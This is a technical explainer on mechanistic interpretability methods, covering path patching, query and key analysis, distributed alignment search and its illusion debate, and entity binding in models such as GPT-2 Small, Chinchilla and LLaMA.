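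A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested texts, but the set may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine an output by majority vote. Any set that contains a majority of the components reproduces the output perfectly, even though the model uses all the components.

### How GPT-2 Small picks the indirect object

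In the study that identified the name-mover and S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the John-and-Mary sentences. They wrote 15 templates, used both orders of the names, and filled the gaps with single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Each donor prompt had the same template but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and there was no single correct answer.

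Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. They path patched each head's direct contribution to the logits and found three heads, the name movers, whose replacement greatly reduced the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, they applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at a name. The same name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

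The name movers copy what they attend to, so explaining the model's answer requires explaining why they attend to Mary rather than John. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the queries at the last word. They did not test the keys, arguing that Mary's name comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task.

Path patching the output of each earlier head into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads. Only the queries received the patched outputs, so the resulting drop in logit difference must have come through the queries. Patching all four heads together moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John". In the normal run, then, the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from John.

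### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues proposed that they pass on two signals. A token signal identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal identifies the place to avoid. To separate them, the researchers built donor prompts that changed one signal or both. For example, exchanging the two names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves John as the repeated name. They then copied the outputs of the S-inhibition heads into the base run and measured the logit difference:

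| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer the wrong name, whereas reversing the token signal alone only halved its preference for the right one. The six results are close to the sum 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal. The average error is 7 per cent of the unpatched logit difference.

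This experiment replaced the heads' whole outputs and recomputed everything downstream, so the results include effects that don't pass through the name movers' queries. But the attention patterns support the query explanation, because when both signals were reversed, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, later found a single direction in activation space that carries the position information.

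The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position in the text. Patching from donor prompts with a longer opening but the same distance gave a logit difference of 3.57, compared with 3.56 before patching.

Wang and colleagues then traced the position signal back to heads that attend from the second "John" to the first one or to the token just after it. The signal enters the S-inhibition heads mainly through their values. Patching the earlier heads' outputs from donors with a different position signal caused at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from donors with a different repeated name in the same places caused less than 8 per cent of it, so the token signal must arrive mostly by another route.

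Two of these earlier heads are induction heads. The researchers path-patched other heads into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" and found that two previous-token heads mattered. A similar test of the queries found no significant effect. These results agree with the usual description of induction.

The final circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over the three-name prompts, the model kept 87 per cent of its original logit difference.

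### Backup heads

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little now promoted the correct name, as did one of the negative name movers. They selected eight of the newly active heads as backup name movers. Four of these already resembled name movers before the intervention, while others attended equally to both names or more to John.

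The cause of this backup behaviour is uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to work without some components because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

Some of the compensation needs no change in what later heads do. Removing a head's output can change the scale factor that layer normalisation applies to the residual stream, which strengthens the contributions that remain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, across many layers, this rescaling offset around 30 per cent of the removed head's direct effect on average. The estimate is rough because it covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and values below 0 or above 100 per cent were set to the nearest limit.

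So a QK patch can change attention a lot while barely changing the logits. A new query might make the name movers attend to John while backup heads continue to supply "Mary". Measuring the name movers' attention weights reveals the shift. To estimate how much the later parts of the model offset or amplified the patch, one can run it twice, once with all later components recomputed and once with the later heads and normalisation factors frozen at their base values, and take the difference between the two effects on the logits.

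Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of circuit heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random groups or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a targeted search found groups whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the full model diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original value. The circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the full model contains alternatives that the circuit lacks.

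### Later tests of the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 Small gets just under 1 per cent of these sentences wrong, and the published circuit doesn't explain most of those errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the circuit with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages. The circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. A gap remained when they compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided.

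Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75 per cent of the model's 225 errors, up from 14 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. They used patching to find out how the extended circuit reproduced the 137 additional errors.

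In these experiments, both runs used the same prompt, with the extended circuit as the donor and the published circuit as the base. When the change in the S-inhibition heads' contribution was path-patched into the name movers' queries, with the keys and values held fixed, the published circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. This supports the original finding that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, and shows that these heads can steer the name movers to the wrong name.

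The object in the sentence affected this signal. In prompts that ended with phrases like "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs constant, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so a large part of the object's influence passed through those heads.

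Zhang and colleagues also tested the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Replacing the keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the errors, and replacing them at any other position reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 errors could be reproduced by replacing either the queries or the keys. The relevant changes came from five first-layer heads that process the name. A key at "Mary" may well contain nothing about her role in the sentence, as Wang and colleagues argued, but it still affects how strongly the name movers retrieve her name. This effect appears in a small set of errors, so it doesn't show that the keys matter as much on typical prompts.

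In another reassessment, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that the task has a single circuit. They trained a search method to find sets of connections in GPT-2 that perform the task when all other connections are set to zero, penalising it for reusing connections from earlier solutions. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With either set alone, the model ranked the correct name higher on every test prompt. The sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 distinct connections in the two sets.

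Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup behaviour, in which heads become important after an intervention disables others. They argue that several mechanisms coexist during normal operation, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many small circuits can do the task. The search optimised each set of connections to work while nearly all the model's connections were zeroed, a state the model never enters on its own. When they removed the smaller set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the larger set's 1,289 connections were still active. The larger set therefore doesn't simply take over when the smaller one is missing.

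Path patching shows that changing the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries changes the answer in the otherwise intact model. This result holds whether or not the circuit is unique, and it doesn't establish whether other components could also produce the answer.

### Normalisation

Because layer normalisation rescales the stream before it enters a head, a patch can change a query even if it alters only a direction that the head does not read. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 in the direction that the toy query reads and 8 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 10, and dividing by the length reduces the first component to 0.6. If a patch removes the unrelated component, the length falls to 6 and the first component becomes 1 after division. If the original query gave A a score of 6, the new one gives it 10.

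Freezing the scale factor at its base value removes this effect. Contributions from different components then add up exactly, which makes it easier to identify what each component contributed. Wang and colleagues instead recomputed the factor, which shows what the altered model would do. Running both versions separates the effect of a component's content from its effect on the scale. Some models also normalise the query and key vectors, and in those models the patched contribution has to pass through that step too.

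### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream before the first layer, so patching a query or key can change both position and content. In models with rotary embeddings, a key copied to another position after its rotation keeps the angle of its old position, which can change the attention score considerably.

If a query is (6, 0), a key is (1, 0), and each token of distance adds 30 degrees to the angle between them, their score at a distance of two tokens is 6 × cos 60° = 3. Suppose an experimenter replaces this key with an identical one from the donor, where it is five tokens from the query. The score stays at 3 if the experimenter copies the key before rotation, but becomes 6 × cos 150°, or about −5.2, if they copy it after rotation, even though the key's content hasn't changed.

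An experimenter can also keep a key's content but rotate it as if it were at another distance, to measure how much of the score depends on distance alone. Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the effect of distance is less regular than in this example.

### Keys shared between heads

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value vectors but compute separate queries. This reduces the data that the model has to store while generating text. Wessel studied three such models. Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so two query heads share each key. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each key.

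A query patch still affects a single head. A patch to a shared key can redirect every head in the group, so its effect on the output is that of the whole group. Wessel used TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, which gives each query head its own copy of the key and value matrices. An experimenter can then change the key that one head receives while the others keep the original. Without separate copies, the experimenter can patch the shared key and restore the other heads' base attention patterns. Both methods measure the route through one head, although a real change in the residual stream at that position would reach every head that shares the key.

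## Finding what information the query and key carry

A query patch can show that a head's query redirects its attention, and path patching can show which earlier component caused the change, but neither shows what the query encodes. When a head selects option B in a multiple-choice question, its query might specify the letter B, the second item in a list, or a particular position in the text. On ordinary questions, all of these pick out the same token. To find out which one the query specifies, researchers look for the few directions in the query and key vectors that determine the match, then alter the prompts and see when the match fails.

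### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on Chinchilla, a model far larger than those in earlier circuit studies. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. The researchers gave it questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the model had to produce a letter.

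Smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do this. With five solved examples in the prompt, the full model chose the correct letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The smaller model did slightly better (32 per cent) when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the full model makes this connection, on six topics where it performed well.

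Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, together supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's logit. The most interesting were the "correct letter heads", which attend from the final token to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit.

In a multiple-choice prompt, the label "B" comes before the text of option B, and no position can attend to later ones, so the key at "B" can't contain whether option B is correct. This suggests that the query carries the answer. But the keys could still carry it indirectly, because a label can hold information about the options before it. A head could ignore every label that follows the correct option and attend to the last one left. Lieberum and colleagues thought that one head, L30 H45 (head 45 in layer 30), might do something like this.

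To find the source of the query signal, they path patched the outputs of earlier components at the final token into the correct letter heads and measured the attention to the correct letter. L24 H18, which attends from the final token to the end of the correct option's text, had the largest and most consistent effect. Patching it changed the answer a lot, although it contributed little to the logits directly, as expected of a head that acts through other heads' queries. L19 H51 and L26 H20 had similar attention patterns, and the researchers called all three heads "content gatherers". They described this part of the circuit as preliminary and did not work out how the content gatherers find the correct option.

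### The four terms of the score

Lieberum and colleagues next sampled 1,024 prompts and recorded each correct letter head's query at the final token and its keys at the four labels. They split each vector into its mean over the dataset (μ) and a remainder specific to the prompt (δ):

q = q_μ + q_δ,  k = k_μ + k_δ

The dot product then has four terms:

| Term | Same at all four labels? | What it can do |
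|---|---|---|
| q_μ · k_μ | Yes | Favour labels over other tokens in every prompt |
| q_δ · k_μ | Yes | Favour labels over other tokens more in some prompts than in others |
| q_μ · k_δ | No | Favour particular labels with the same query in every prompt |
| q_δ · k_δ | No | Match this prompt's query to a particular label |

The two terms that contain k_μ raise or lower all four labels' scores equally, so they can't make the head favor one of A, B, C and D over the others. The term q_μ · k_δ could identify the correct answer if the keys marked it, since a fixed query could then match that mark. When the researchers measured the terms, only q_δ · k_δ distinguished the correct label. Because the heads attended almost exclusively to labels, the researchers supposed that q_μ separates labels from all other tokens, but they did not test this.

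They then pooled the q_δ and k_δ vectors of each head and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance. In this three-dimensional space, the keys of L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, formed four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the cluster of the correct letter but were more spread out, perhaps because the model's answer was sometimes uncertain.

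Four points around a common mean span at most three dimensions, so a head needs at most three components to distinguish four options. The number of components therefore doesn't indicate whether the clusters represent letters or places in a list. The clusters are evidence against matching by absolute position, because the keys grouped by label even though the labels occurred at different positions in different prompts.

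A direction can account for much of the variance without affecting the head's behaviour, so Lieberum and colleagues tested the three components with a patch:

1. Take the final token's query and the four label keys from a donor prompt, and keep only their means and the three components.
2. Put them in the corresponding places in the base run and calculate the head's attention pattern.
3. Use this pattern only at the final token, with the base run's values and with the head's attention at all other positions unchanged.

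They patched only the final token because they had built the approximation from queries at that position alone. The reduced vectors had the same effect as the full ones from the same donors, so the discarded 20 to 35 per cent of the variance made no difference to how these heads selected among A, B, C and D. The query and the keys both came from the donor, so this patch didn't test either separately.

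### Changing the labels

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three components encoded "Nth item in a list", and altered the prompts to test this. Replacing the line breaks with other separators or removing the opening sentence made no significant difference. Other changes did:

| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | The three components did as well as the full vectors |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | The three components recovered a third to a half of the loss |
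| 1, 2, 3, 4 | The model did badly even without a patch, and the correct letter heads hardly contributed |

The loss here is the negative log probability of the correct label. The result for the new labels O, E, B and P was between two extremes. The components should have been useless for these labels if they had encoded only the letters A to D, and should have worked as well as before if they had encoded only an item's place in the list.

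A possible reason is that the prompt-specific parts of the queries and keys were shorter under the new labels. Those of the keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, and those of the queries mostly did too. The shortening can matter a great deal because the score is proportional to the product of the two lengths. Suppose the correct label's score is 6 higher than that of each of the other three, which gives it a weight of 0.99. If the query and key parts both shrink by half, the gap falls to 1.5 and the weight to 0.60.

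Lieberum and colleagues therefore called "Nth item" only a partial explanation. The components seemed to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Alternatively, the model may have had a general list feature that worked best for A, B, C, D because it had seen such lists so often in training. Neither explanation is enough to predict what the heads would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. With numbered options, they noticed that the values seemed intact while the attention was close to zero, which suggests that the QK circuit had failed while the OV circuit still worked. They described this observation as anecdotal.

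### Copy suppression in an idealised setting

The Chinchilla researchers used a set of prompts to infer what the queries and keys meant. If a hypothesis applies to every token in the vocabulary, one can also test it on a head's weights. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit.

"Copy Suppression" (McDougall et al., 2023) proposes that attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The query at "and" carries this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely.

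One test of the QK part gave the head artificial inputs. The query input was a token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. The key input was the first feedforward block's output for a single token with no context. Every pair of tokens in the vocabulary was scored, and for 95.72 per cent of query tokens, the highest-scoring key was the same token as the query.

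GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so the head might produce this result just by matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the key-side vectors on both sides. The matching token then ranked much lower, which suggests that the head responds to predictions and doesn't just match similar vectors.

They also found that the artificial inputs did not fully capture how the head behaves on real text. In the 5 per cent of predictions where the head helped most, the two tokens it attended to most had an average attention weight of 0.21. When they kept only the part of the key input that matched the idealised vector, the weight fell by a median of 0.09. With a more realistic vector, taken from a run in which tokens could attend only to themselves and the start of the text, the median fall was 0.06. Keeping only the unembedding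 direction in the query also often lowered the attention considerably.

Two further tests show how much the measured success depends on what the experimenter keeps. In the first, the researchers kept the head's real attention weights only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted, and replaced the rest of the output with averages. This preserved 95.2 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. In the second, they recalculated the attention using only the unembedding directions in the query, which preserved 25 per cent. Adding the directions of related words, and a learned scale and offset for each token, raised this to 61 per cent.

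The head's useful attention falls mostly on strongly predicted tokens, but the unembedding direction doesn't determine how much attention each one receives. The 95.2 per cent figure is also less specific to this head than it looks, because similar filters preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. On indirect-object sentences, the part of the query perpendicular to the name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more to the head's choice of name than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues did not know what this perpendicular part represents. They also said they had not explained when or how strongly copy suppression occurs, or shown that the mechanism is the same in larger models.

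### Distributed alignment search

Lieberum and colleagues chose their directions by variance, and McDougall and colleagues took theirs from the model's vocabulary. One can also train a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method, distributed alignment search (DAS). It works on any internal vector. To apply it to a head's query, the experimenter would proceed as follows:

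1. State the variable that the query is supposed to carry, such as whether the correct name comes first or second.
2. Collect pairs of prompts in which this variable differs, and work out what the model should answer if the base run had the donor's value of the variable.
3. Start with a random direction v of length one, and replace only the part of the query that lies along it: q_patched = q_base + [v · (q_donor − q_base)] v
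4. Run the rest of the model, compare its answer with the expected one, and adjust v by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers stop improving, then test v on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patched runs that give the expected answer. A score of 100 per cent for every variable means every tested intervention had the same effect on the network as on the hypothesis, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains.

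A variable may need more than one direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of DAS, which transforms the whole vector into separate subspaces, one for each variable and one for everything that doesn't affect behaviour. Experimenters originally had to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this search with a mask learned along with the directions.

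Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the variable is labeled correctly. The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for two small tasks, judging equality and judging whether one word entails another. But the subspace for entailment turned out to consist of representations of the individual words.

Lieberum and colleagues compared DAS with their own approach. They thought that directions chosen by variance were less likely to overfit the hypothesis, because the choice doesn't depend on the desired answer. However, choosing directions this way can more easily miss a subspace that matters but varies little.

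### How a patch can create its own effect

A trained direction can also change the model's answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the toy head's query has a third coordinate that none of the keys read. The base query is (6, 0, 0) and the donor query is (6, 0, 16). The two runs behave identically, since the only difference is in the unread coordinate. Now patch along v = (0, 1, 1)/√2, which mixes the unread coordinate with the one that B's key reads:

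| What the patch replaces | Resulting query | Score of A | Score of B | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 1.985 |
| The whole query | (6, 0, 16) | 6 | 0 | 1.985 |
| The part along v | (6, 8, 8) | 6 | 8 | −1.523 |
| Everything except the part along v | (6, −8, 8) | 6 | −8 | 1.995 |

The patch along v makes the head attend to B, even though the donor's query contains nothing that favours B. The difference in the third coordinate makes the patch large, and v carries half of that difference into the second coordinate. Training can find such directions because it optimises for the change in the answer.

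Patching a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues, who also found a direction for the position signal in the indirect-object task, called this an interpretability illusion. An illusory direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which can affect the output but doesn't normally differ. They used DAS to find a direction in one of GPT-2 Small's feedforward layers that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task's circuit. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it.

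Makelov and colleagues argued that such directions probably exist in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate a feature. They considered it implausible that each of these layers really represents the feature twice, in two subspaces that cancel each other out. However, they did not reject subspace patching altogether. They found a direction for the position signal in the residual stream, checked it with further experiments on how the model uses it, and concluded that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

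### The dispute over the illusion

Several developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the proposed test for an illusion can reject a good direction. The test removes the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checks whether the remaining part still has most of the effect.

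They applied it to a small example network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of 5. But with output weights of (0, 2, 1), part of this direction has no effect on the output, and removing that part lowers the patched output to 1.8, an 80 per cent loss of the patch's effect.

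The same calculation removes only 60 per cent of the effect of (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered illusory, so here the test favours the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues noted that the original code also rescales the remaining part to length one, and expected this to make matters worse. In this network, rescaling instead restores the full effect for both directions, so neither version of the test can identify the correct one.

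Wu and colleagues concluded that these cases reflect the geometry of the network and should not be called illusions. A network's activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may have components along some of them. They also doubted the evidence from GPT-2 Small. In the feedforward layers, the trained directions had an interchange accuracy of only 0.0 to 4.2 per cent, while the model got 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They regarded this as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on the model Alpaca, they had seen accuracies around 85 per cent.

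The low accuracy weakens the claim that these directions would have fooled a careful researcher, but it doesn't explain why a direction in an almost irrelevant layer halved the logit difference. The geometric objection applies to the test Makelov and colleagues used, but comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector avoids it. In the small network, patching the correct direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden state.

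### Comparing a learned patch with the whole vector

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison systematically. Patching the whole state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits at that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that if one splits the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must push the output in the opposite direction.

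For example, suppose the state changes by (1, 0) between the runs, and the output increases by one for each unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the change (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction contributes −0.207. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the change (1, 0) and the new gradient (0, 1) still changes the output by 0.5. That direction combines a disconnected part (the first coordinate) with a dormant part (the second), as Makelov and colleagues described.

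Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effect of patching with DAS depended largely on the training objective. They first patched the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They trained DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the donor's answer. Across fourteen models, the resulting effect exceeded that of replacing the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole state, it typically came within 3 per cent.

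They also patched 18,221 locations in six models with between 124 million and 1 billion parameters. At 16,489 of these locations, patching the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt.

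### Results with frozen attention

To find out how the learned patches worked, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated them with all later attention patterns frozen at their base values:

| Effect, summed over locations | Share that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|
| Patching the whole state | 10% |
| Patching the learned direction | 39% |
| Excess of the learned direction over the whole state | 58% |
| Learned direction where the whole state has no significant positive effect | 75% |

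In one example, the model read a film review containing the word "cherished". Patching the whole state at this word in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect on the answer that replacing the prompt had, while patching the learned direction had 86 per cent. With attention frozen, the figure for the learned direction fell to 9 per cent, so nearly all of the extra effect came from changing where later heads attended.

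The algebra of the score shows how this can happen. Suppose a head's score changes at the rate a as the state changes, and the state differs by Δ between the runs. To first order, a whole patch changes the score by a · Δ, whereas the best single direction changes it by

½ (a · Δ + |a| |Δ|)

Even when the head reads none of the difference, so that a · Δ is zero, the patch can raise the score by half the product of the two lengths. In the toy example, B's key has length 1 and the queries differ by 16, which gives the increase of 8 in B's score. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this formula predicted where learned patches would act through attention no better than simpler predictors did.

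These experiments patched parts of the residual stream, never a query or key alone, so the percentages don't measure how often a learned query patch would mislead. They also tested only single directions inside the network. Still, the results weaken the common argument that a direction belongs to the QK circuit if a learned patch along it makes a head attend to the expected token. The patch can produce that shift in attention where the model's own activations would not.

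### What a subspace patch must show

A subspace patch, like a patch of a whole vector, supports a claim about a QK circuit only if it changes the head's query or key and leaves its values alone. Path patching a direction of the residual stream into a single query meets this condition. But one head reads only a small part of the stream, so the training that selects the direction can choose from many that the head doesn't read. The residual stream then loses much of the safety that Makelov and colleagues attributed to it.

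The experimenter should also patch the whole query with the same prompt pairs. With the keys fixed, each score is a linear function of the query, so the rule of Tanyel and Ayvaz is exact here, provided the model doesn't normalise the query afterwards. Patching the subspace and patching the rest of the query change the gap between two scores by amounts that add up to the change from patching the whole query. In the toy example, patching the subspace raises B's score by 8 and patching the rest lowers it by 8. These changes cancel in the scores, but patching the rest changes the metric by only 0.010, because the head already attends almost entirely to A.

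Patching a subspace can legitimately have a larger effect than patching the whole query. If the donor changes both the correct name and its place, the query may carry two signals that favour different tokens, and patching only one removes the opposing effect of the other. Makelov and colleagues' direction for the position signal also had a larger effect than the full residual vector, reducing the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the full vector. Prompt pairs that change only one property make this explanation less likely. If the subspace still has a larger effect with these pairs, that is not evidence that the head normally uses it.

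Having the same effect as the whole hidden state does not prove that a direction is correct, either. In the small network that copies its input, the supposedly illusory direction and the correct one both match that effect exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable.

The meaning of a subspace therefore needs separate tests. Changing the labels was one such test in Chinchilla, because it altered the letters but kept the order of the options. With DAS, experimenters can train on one set of prompts and test on another where the competing interpretations predict different attention. They can also check that the subspace receives its information from the component that path patching identified. In Chinchilla, they would patch in only the part of L24 H18's output that reaches the three query components,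 and measure whether the correct letter heads still shift their attention to the donor's answer.

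## Testing rival accounts of how models look up bound entities

To answer "Ann has the cup, Bob has the pen. What does Bob have?", a model has to connect Bob with the pen, which researchers call entity binding. The model can't have learned the answer in training, so its activations on this prompt must record who has what. An attention head must then bring "pen" to the last position, because only attention moves information between positions. The head's query might specify the second object in the text, the object that belongs to Bob, or "pen" itself, if an earlier step has already identified it. All three queries select the same token here, so an experiment to distinguish them needs prompts on which they select different tokens.

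### Three accounts that predict different answers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, call these accounts positional, lexical and reflexive, and designed prompt pairs to separate them. In a small pair of this kind, the base prompt is "Ann has the cup, Bob has the pen, Cara has the map, Dan has the hat. What does Dan have?" The donor is "Bob has the cup, Ann has the map, Cara has the pen, Dan has the hat. What does Ann have?" The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token from the donor into the base run, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but hasn't yet retrieved it:

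| What the last position uses | Its content in the donor | Answer in the patched base run |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the pair (positional) | Second | pen |
| Name in the question (lexical) | Ann | cup |
| Pointer to the answer (reflexive) | map | map |
| Nothing that the patch replaces | – | hat |

The text needs four pairs so that each account predicts its own object and none predicts the original answer.

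"Map" is also the donor's answer, so patching in an already retrieved answer would give the same result as patching in a pointer. A second donor removes this ambiguity by replacing "map" with "ring", which doesn't occur in the base prompt. A retrieved answer would make the model output "ring", whereas a pointer to "ring" would have nothing to match.

A pointer to the answer solves a problem with word order. To answer "Who has the pen?", the model has to find "Bob", but the key at "Bob" can't contain information about the pen because the pen comes later. Labels in Chinchilla's multiple-choice questions had the same limitation. The position of "pen" can, however, store a pointer to "Bob". The model then copies this pointer to the question and uses it at the last position to find the name.

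### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, called a binding ID. To find Bob's object, the model would look for the object with Bob's tag. They tested this mainly in LLaMA-30b, with texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in.

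They first replaced the residual stream at one country, in all layers, with its value from another text, and held the states of the base text's other tokens fixed. The model then connected the first person with the new country. When they replaced both the first person and the country, the model gave the new country's capital when asked about the new person, and nearly uniform predictions when asked about the old one. Each token's state thus seems to hold the token's identity and its tag, and little else that matters for this task.

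If the tag is a vector that the model adds to the token's representation, subtracting one tag and adding the other should exchange the pairs. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then exchanged the tags of the countries, the people or both. They scored the answers against the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
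|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also transferred between tasks. On texts with three pairs, accuracy was 80 per cent with tags estimated from sentences about people and fruit, 88 per cent with tags from the capitals task itself, and about 30 per cent, roughly chance, without tags.

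These tags may record the order of the pairs. Since Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many names, the difference vector contains little about any particular person. They showed that the tag isn't the token's distance from the question. When they altered the rotation of the keys so that the two people appeared to exchange places, the answers barely changed. Exchanging the countries had a small effect, which they attributed to a general preference for later tokens. This test doesn't rule out an order tag such as "second", because the tag would be part of the activation that appears to move.

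The rotation test acts only on attention scores, since the model doesn't rotate values. But it changes the scores of every head that reads those tokens, so it can't identify a particular QK circuit. The tag exchange is even less specific, because it changes both the keys and the values at a country. The last position might use the tag to decide which country to attend to. Or it might read both countries along with their tags, and later layers might select one. Using the altered state to compute only the keys, and keeping the values from the base run, would distinguish these possibilities. Feng and Steinhardt did not run this test. They speculated that certain heads might compare tags, because an attention score is a product of two vectors.

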